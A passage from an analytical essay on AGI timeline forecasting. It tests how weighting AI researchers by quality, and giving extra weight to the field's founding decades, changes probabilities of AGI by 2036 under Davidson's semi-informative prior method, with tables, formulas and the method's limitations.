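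None of these comparisons covers AI, and all of them rate discoveries rather than researchers. If physicists are right that the 1920s were better than the 1980s, the reason could be that quantum mechanics offered unusually good problems. Paul Dirac, one of its founders, supposedly said that second-rate physicists could do first-rate work at that time.

### How much a founding weight changes the total

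Fortunately, the choice of weight makes little difference to the total, because so few people worked on AI in the early decades. In the illustrative series, the years from 1956 to 1976 contain about 677 of the 76,000 researcher-years up to 2020. The table multiplies only those 677 by a weight and counts all later years at 1:

| Weight for 1956–1976 | Total by 2020 | Share from 1956–1976 | Growth of the total, 2020 to 2036 |
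|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76,100 | 0.9% | 5.3-fold |
| 3.6 | 77,900 | 3.1% | 5.2-fold |
| 10 | 82,200 | 8.2% | 5.0-fold |
| 30 | 95,800 | 21% | 4.4-fold |
| 112 | 151,000 | 50% | 3.2-fold |

Giving researcher-years from the founding decades a tenfold weight raises the total by 8% and hardly changes its future growth. Each of those researcher-years would have to count as about 112 for the founding decades to equal all the later ones up to 2020.

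Even a weight of 10 is hard to justify by ability. If we assume the largest defensible differences between scientists, only about one researcher in 150 deserves a weight that high, yet the whole cohort would have to average it. The series grows from ten researchers in 1956 to about 80 in 1976. If the original ten each deserved a weight of 10 and stayed for all twenty years, and everyone who joined them was ordinary, the average weight for the period would be 3.7.

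The selection effect leads to a similar figure. With a *b* of 0.7, the lowest value that seemed reasonable for AI, an average researcher-year from 1956–1976 is worth about 3.6 later ones. The square-root rule (a *b* of 0.5) gives about 8. A weight between 1 and 4 for the founding decades is therefore defensible, and it would raise the total by less than 3%.

A *b* of 0.7 reduces growth after 2020 from 5.3-fold to 3.2-fold, because the average weight keeps falling as the field expands. A founding weight of 3.6 reduces it only to 5.2-fold. Adding a founding weight for ability to such a *b* would count the early researchers' advantage twice, since *b* already gives them more weight.

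The result depends more on how many pioneers there were. If AI had 100 researchers in 1956 instead of ten, and the number in 2020 were unchanged, the first twenty years would contain 3.7% of all researcher-years. Weighting those years tenfold would then raise the total by a third, and the total would grow 2.5-fold between 2020 and 2036 instead of 3.0-fold. But a cohort ten times as large would be less select, which makes an average weight that high even less likely.

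## How much does quality-weighting change the probability of AGI?

Quality-weighting lowers Davidson's estimate slightly or not at all. His researcher-year method gives about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. If the average AI researcher's weight falls as the field grows, with a *b* of 0.7, the chance drops to about 6%. But if average weight has fallen in the same way in other fields, the chance stays at 8%. The effect is small because of how he converts a count of effort into a probability.

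### From Laplace's rule to the semi-informative prior

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes beforehand that every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *N* trials without a success, the estimated chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*N* + 2). Davidson counts 64 years of AI research without AGI up to 2020, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the following year and 20% for the 16 years to 2036.

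The rule also implies that the Dartmouth participants should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly. These probabilities also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. Monthly trials would raise the ten-year figure to 99%.

Davidson keeps the constant unknown chance but replaces the initial 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, *f*. He then has to decide how quickly failures should lower the estimate. He does this with imaginary earlier results, which he calls virtual successes and failures. With an *f* of 1/300 and one virtual success, it is as if someone had already seen one success and 299 failures before 1956. After *n* real failures, the estimated chance for the next trial is

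$$\frac{1}{1/f+n/s}$$

where *s* is the number of virtual successes. With one virtual success, 64 years of failure lower the estimate from 1/300 to 1/364. With ten, they lower it only to about 1/306, and with a tenth of one, they lower it to 1/940. Davidson considers values between 0.5 and 1 reasonable and mostly uses 1.

To get the chance of AGI over several years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure and subtract the result from 1. For the 16 years to 2036, the chance that every year fails is

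$$\frac{363}{364}\times\frac{364}{365}\times\dots\times\frac{378}{379}=\frac{363}{379}$$

because everything in between cancels. That leaves a 16/379, or 4.2%, chance of success. In general, with one virtual success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials after *n* failures is

$$P=\frac{m}{1/f-1+n+m}$$

The 64 years without AGI lower the probability only modestly here. Without those failures, the chance of AGI over 16 years would be 5.1%. Someone who thought from the start that AGI would probably take centuries should not be very surprised that it didn't arrive within 64 years.

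### Choosing the first-trial probability

The first-trial probability therefore matters most, and it is also the hardest input to estimate. Davidson looks for guidance in four groups of comparable cases:

- **Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build.** He lists 11 that succeeded, after a median of 75 years. Allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he suggests 1/300, which gives AGI a 25% chance within 100 years of effort.
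- **Technologies that fields are trying to build now.** If each had a first-trial probability much above 1/100, we would have to expect an implausible number of transformative inventions in the next decade.
- **Past technologies that transformed work and society.** There have been perhaps two, which suggests a figure below 1/130.
- **Well-known mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians have resolved them at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year.

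He calls all of these arguments fairly weak. He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value. (Epoch AI's guide to the method gives his best guess as 4%, but that is the resulting probability by 2036.)

### Why a trial is a 1% rise in effort

When Davidson switches from calendar years to researcher-years, a trial becomes a 1% rise in the cumulative total. The rule follows from Charles Jones's growth model. If $R$ is cumulative researcher-years and $\phi$ is below 1, the model gives

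$$A=c\,R^{1/(1-\phi)}$$

where $A$ is the level of AI technology and $c$ is a constant. A 1% rise in $R$ then raises $A$ by the same percentage whether the field is small or large. For instance, it raises $A$ by 2.01% if $\phi$ is 0.5 and by 0.5% if $\phi$ is −1. If every 1% rise in technology is equally likely to produce AGI, every 1% rise in effort must be too.

The condition that $\phi$ is below 1 has good support. The number of researchers grew exponentially during the 20th century while technology improved at a roughly constant rate, whereas a $\phi$ of 1 or more would have made progress accelerate. The assumption of equal chances is more debatable. Davidson defends it as a way of expressing uncertainty about how much effort AGI needs, since estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

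Davidson rejects the obvious alternative of counting every researcher-year as a trial, because a thousand years of failure ought to make people more pessimistic than that definition implies. A field that grows by 11% a year does about a tenth of all its research to date in the latest year, so even after a thousand years of failure, the estimated chance of success in the next year would still be about 10%.

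The new trials also need a first-trial probability. Davidson assumes that his calendar-year estimate would be right for a field growing at a typical rate, which he puts at 4.3% a year. Such a field grows by 1% about 4.2 times a year, while AI, growing at 11%, does so about 10.5 times. A year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 typical years, so the 64 years of failure become 159 and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. The formula then gives 8.0%.

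### Adding the weights

The exponent *b* scales the growth of AI effort, so weighting changes only how many typical years a year of AI research is worth. Call this number *k*:

$$k=\frac{b\,\ln(1.11)}{\ln(1.043)},\qquad P=\frac{km}{1/f-1+k(n+m)}$$

The table below gives the chance of AGI by 2036 when *n* = 64 and *m* = 16. In the calendar-years column, *k* = 1.

| First-trial probability | Calendar years | *b* = 1 | *b* = 0.7 | *b* = 0.5 |
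|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 13.3% | 11.7% | 10.0% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 8.0% | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Halving *b* never halves the probability, because it reduces the number of past failures as well as the number of future chances. If the headcount overstates the real effort put into AI, the failure to build AGI so far is weaker evidence that AGI is hard to build. This offset is small when the first-trial probability is low, because past failures then have little effect on the estimate, and it grows as the first-trial probability rises. With Laplace's first-trial probability of 50%, the offset would be almost complete, and the probability of AGI would be about 20% for any of these values of *b*.

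Even under the square-root rule, the central estimate stays above the 4.2% for calendar years, because weighted AI effort would still grow faster than a typical field, at 5.4% a year. The two growth rates would match if *b* were about 0.4.

### If other fields have weaker recruits too

The table weights AI researchers and leaves the typical field alone. That is hard to justify. The 4.3% is there to represent the kind of field on which Davidson based his first-trial probability, and those fields also expanded and may also have run short of talent. If their weighting exponent is $b_0$, then

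$$k=\frac{b\,\ln(1.11)}{b_0\,\ln(1.043)}$$

When *b* and $b_0$ are equal, they cancel. Quality-weighted effort then grows more slowly everywhere, but AI's growth is as unusual as before and the probability is still 8.0%. Only a difference between AI and other fields matters:

| | Typical field, $b_0$ = 1 | Typical field, $b_0$ = 0.7 | Typical field, $b_0$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, *b* = 1 | 8.0% | 9.7% | 11.4% |
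| AI, *b* = 0.7 | 6.3% | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| AI, *b* = 0.5 | 5.0% | 6.4% | 8.0% |

Quality-weighting could raise the estimated probability of AGI. If AI's pay and prestige have kept its average researcher as able as ever while other fields have had to hire less able researchers, AI's advantage in growth is larger when researchers are weighted by quality than when they are only counted.

Davidson writes in a footnote that one could allow for duplicated work by raising the number of researchers to a power *v* below 1 (the λ of the growth literature), but that this would not change his results. By the same algebra, a power common to AI and the typical field multiplies both growth rates and drops out of their ratio. The adjustment would matter only if duplication were worse in AI than in the typical field.

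### Is the 4.3% already adjusted for quality?

The cancellation depends on treating both growth rates the same way. If the wage-based method used to estimate the 4.3% rate already fully corrected for ability, only AI's 11% rate would need adjusting.

But that method misses most of the decline in ability that Ekerdt and Wu found, which was about 1.2% a year. Subtracting this decline from both growth rates reduces the smaller rate by a larger proportion. AI's growth falls from 11% to 9.6%, while the typical field's falls from 4.3% to 3.0%.

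| Adjustment | AI growth | Typical growth | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 4.3% | 8.0% |
| General decline in both | 9.6% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| General decline in both, plus AI's own expansion (*b* = 0.93) | 8.9% | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| General decline and own expansion, AI only | 8.9% | 4.3% | 7.0% |

The third row fits the evidence on ability best, and the fourth is right if the 4.3% already measures quality properly. The two estimates differ by less than two percentage points and lie on either side of the unweighted one. The adjustment is rough, since the decline in ability is for American researchers from 1960 to 2021 and the 4.3% covers 1930 to 2014. But these figures don't support a large correction in either direction.

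### Extra weight for the founders

Weighting the founding decades more heavily, a separate correction from *b*, has an even smaller effect. It raises the research total for 2020, so the same future research adds a smaller percentage to it. If we keep the number of past failures fixed and count each researcher-year from 1956 to 1976 as ten, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8.0% to 7.7%. Even a weight of 112, which would make the research from those twenty years equal to all later research up to 2020, lowers the chance to 5.7%.

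Giving the founders' years extra weight also adds to the count of past failures. A percentage rise needs a starting total above zero, so the calculation assumes some effort before 1956, about 96 researcher-years in the illustrative series. If the founders' years get extra weight but this earlier effort does not, the cumulative total grows by a larger factor between 1956 and 2020. Including the added failures leaves the 7.7% unchanged to one decimal place and lowers the 5.7% to 5.5%.

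### Larger uncertainties

Other choices in the method change the result much more. Each row below changes one input to the central researcher-year estimate, except the last, which replaces the measure of effort.

| Change | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.0% |
| *b* = 0.7, AI only | 6.3% |
| *b* = 0.5, AI only | 5.0% |
| Half a virtual success instead of one | 5.8% |
| Typical field grows by 8.6% a year | 5.1% |
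| AI research grows by 3% or 21% a year | 3.2% or 11% |
| Count failures only from 2000 | 10% |
| First-trial probability of 1/1000 or 1/100 | 3.3% or 13% |
| Trials based on computing power | 15% |

Varying the first-trial probability within Davidson's preferred range changes the result by ten percentage points. Lowering *b* from 1 to 0.7 changes it by less than two, and by nothing if other fields are similar. The choice of a typical field also matters more than it seems to. The 8.6% is about the fastest growth among the individual fields for which he had data, and using it has almost the same effect as a *b* of 0.5. (His appendix gives a full table for this case, but its heading repeats the 4.3% by mistake.)

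The estimates from computing power define a trial as a 1% rise in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson's 15% is an average of four approaches:

- **Lifetime learning (12%).** This assumes a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years, which he puts at 10²⁴ operations.
- **Evolution (about 17%).** This assumes a 50% chance by the time a run uses as much as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, or 10⁴¹ operations. It ignores failures from before runs reached 10²¹.
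- **An even spread (22%).** This spreads most of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹.
- **Conversion from researcher-years (11%).** This estimates how many doublings of computing power are worth one doubling of research effort.

Quality weights also affect the conversion. According to an analysis by OpenAI, better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. Cumulative researcher-years doubled about once in that time, so Davidson treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. With a *b* of 0.5, effort would have grown by only half a doubling, so a full doubling would be worth about ten doublings of computing power. In his tables, that change lowers the probability from 7.0% to 4.4% if the largest training run in 2036 costs $100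 million, and from 13% to 8.1% if it costs $100 billion. If the typical field has the same *b*, this effect cancels too.

Davidson's overall estimate is also about 8%, but it combines several methods. He initially gives 30% weight each to calendar years, researcher-years and computing power, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can never exist. He then shifts weight away from the methods under which AGI by 2020 was more likely. Because researcher-years are only one part of this mixture, a *b* of 0.5 for AI alone would lower the overall estimate by less than one percentage point.

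### Objections to the method

Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, before the necessary earlier steps, but the simplest version of the model treats it as equally likely in every year. Davidson tested the effect of this assumption by requiring several independent achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty. He held the chance of AGI within the first 100 years fixed so that the results were comparable. Requiring more achievements shifts probability from the early years to later ones. With calendar-year trials, requiring two achievements raised the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9%.

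This reply works only if we don't know how many achievements are still missing. If three independent achievements were missing in 2020, each with a first-trial probability as high as 50%, the chance of completing all three by 2036 would be 0.8%. A sceptic who can name three missing achievements has a strong argument, but has to show that they are independent, since one breakthrough might deliver all three.

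Another worry is that the same arithmetic could make almost anything look likely, even the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that such cases call for different inputs, such as a lower first-trial probability, a much earlier start and more initial weight on impossibility. This is reasonable, but it shows how much the result depends on judgement. He concedes that his judgements might be the same if the definition of AGI were slightly easier or harder to meet, so the method can't give a very precise probability for any one definition.

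The economist Robin Hanson reviewed the work before publication. His *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens by contrasting papers that state their assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them and make readers dig for them. The work's treatment of quality is scattered in this way. Readers have to combine a remark about ideally controlling for quality, a footnote on parallel research and the wage-based data behind the 4.3% to discover that a common *b* cancels.

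The method also takes growth in the number of researchers as given. Davidson acknowledges that people may join a field because it is making impressive progress, in which case rapid growth is evidence that earlier research went well. Counting researchers captures the additional effort but not this evidence. Quality weights could even hide part of it. If successful results attract many ordinary newcomers, a low *b* correctly reduces their contribution to effort, but their arrival is still evidence of how the field is doing.

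### Why these are not current forecasts

The method's most serious limitation is that Davidson deliberately excludes evidence about what AI systems can do. The person in isolation since 1956 has none of this evidence, so the method gives the same answer whether the best system can barely recognise a cat or can do nearly every job. Davidson also leaves out expert surveys and any estimate of how far the field has come. He offers the result as a starting point that people should revise in light of such evidence.

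*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that this method generally gives later dates than models of AI's technical development, though some choices of inputs narrow the gap substantially. According to the paper, the method is mainly useful as an independent check, since the technical models may share the same errors. That is a sensible use, but the method's most important input is uncertain by a factor of ten, so it can reveal only very large errors.

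If there is no AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 years of failure, and ten years will remain until the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and the same growth rates, the chance of AGI in those ten years is 5.0% with a *b* of 1, 4.0% with 0.7 and 3.1% with 0.5. Counting calendar years instead gives 2.6%. These figures are lower than the earlier ones, which start from 2020, mainly because less time remains. They don't account for how quickly AI progressed between 2020 and 2026.

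AI agents that do research make the exclusion harder to maintain. If counting their work raised the growth of effort from 11% to 21% a year after 2026, the 5.0% would become about 6.7%, a larger change than lowering *b* to 0.7 makes. But to choose that growth rate, a forecaster would need to know how much research AI systems can do, which the person in isolation isn't allowed to find out.
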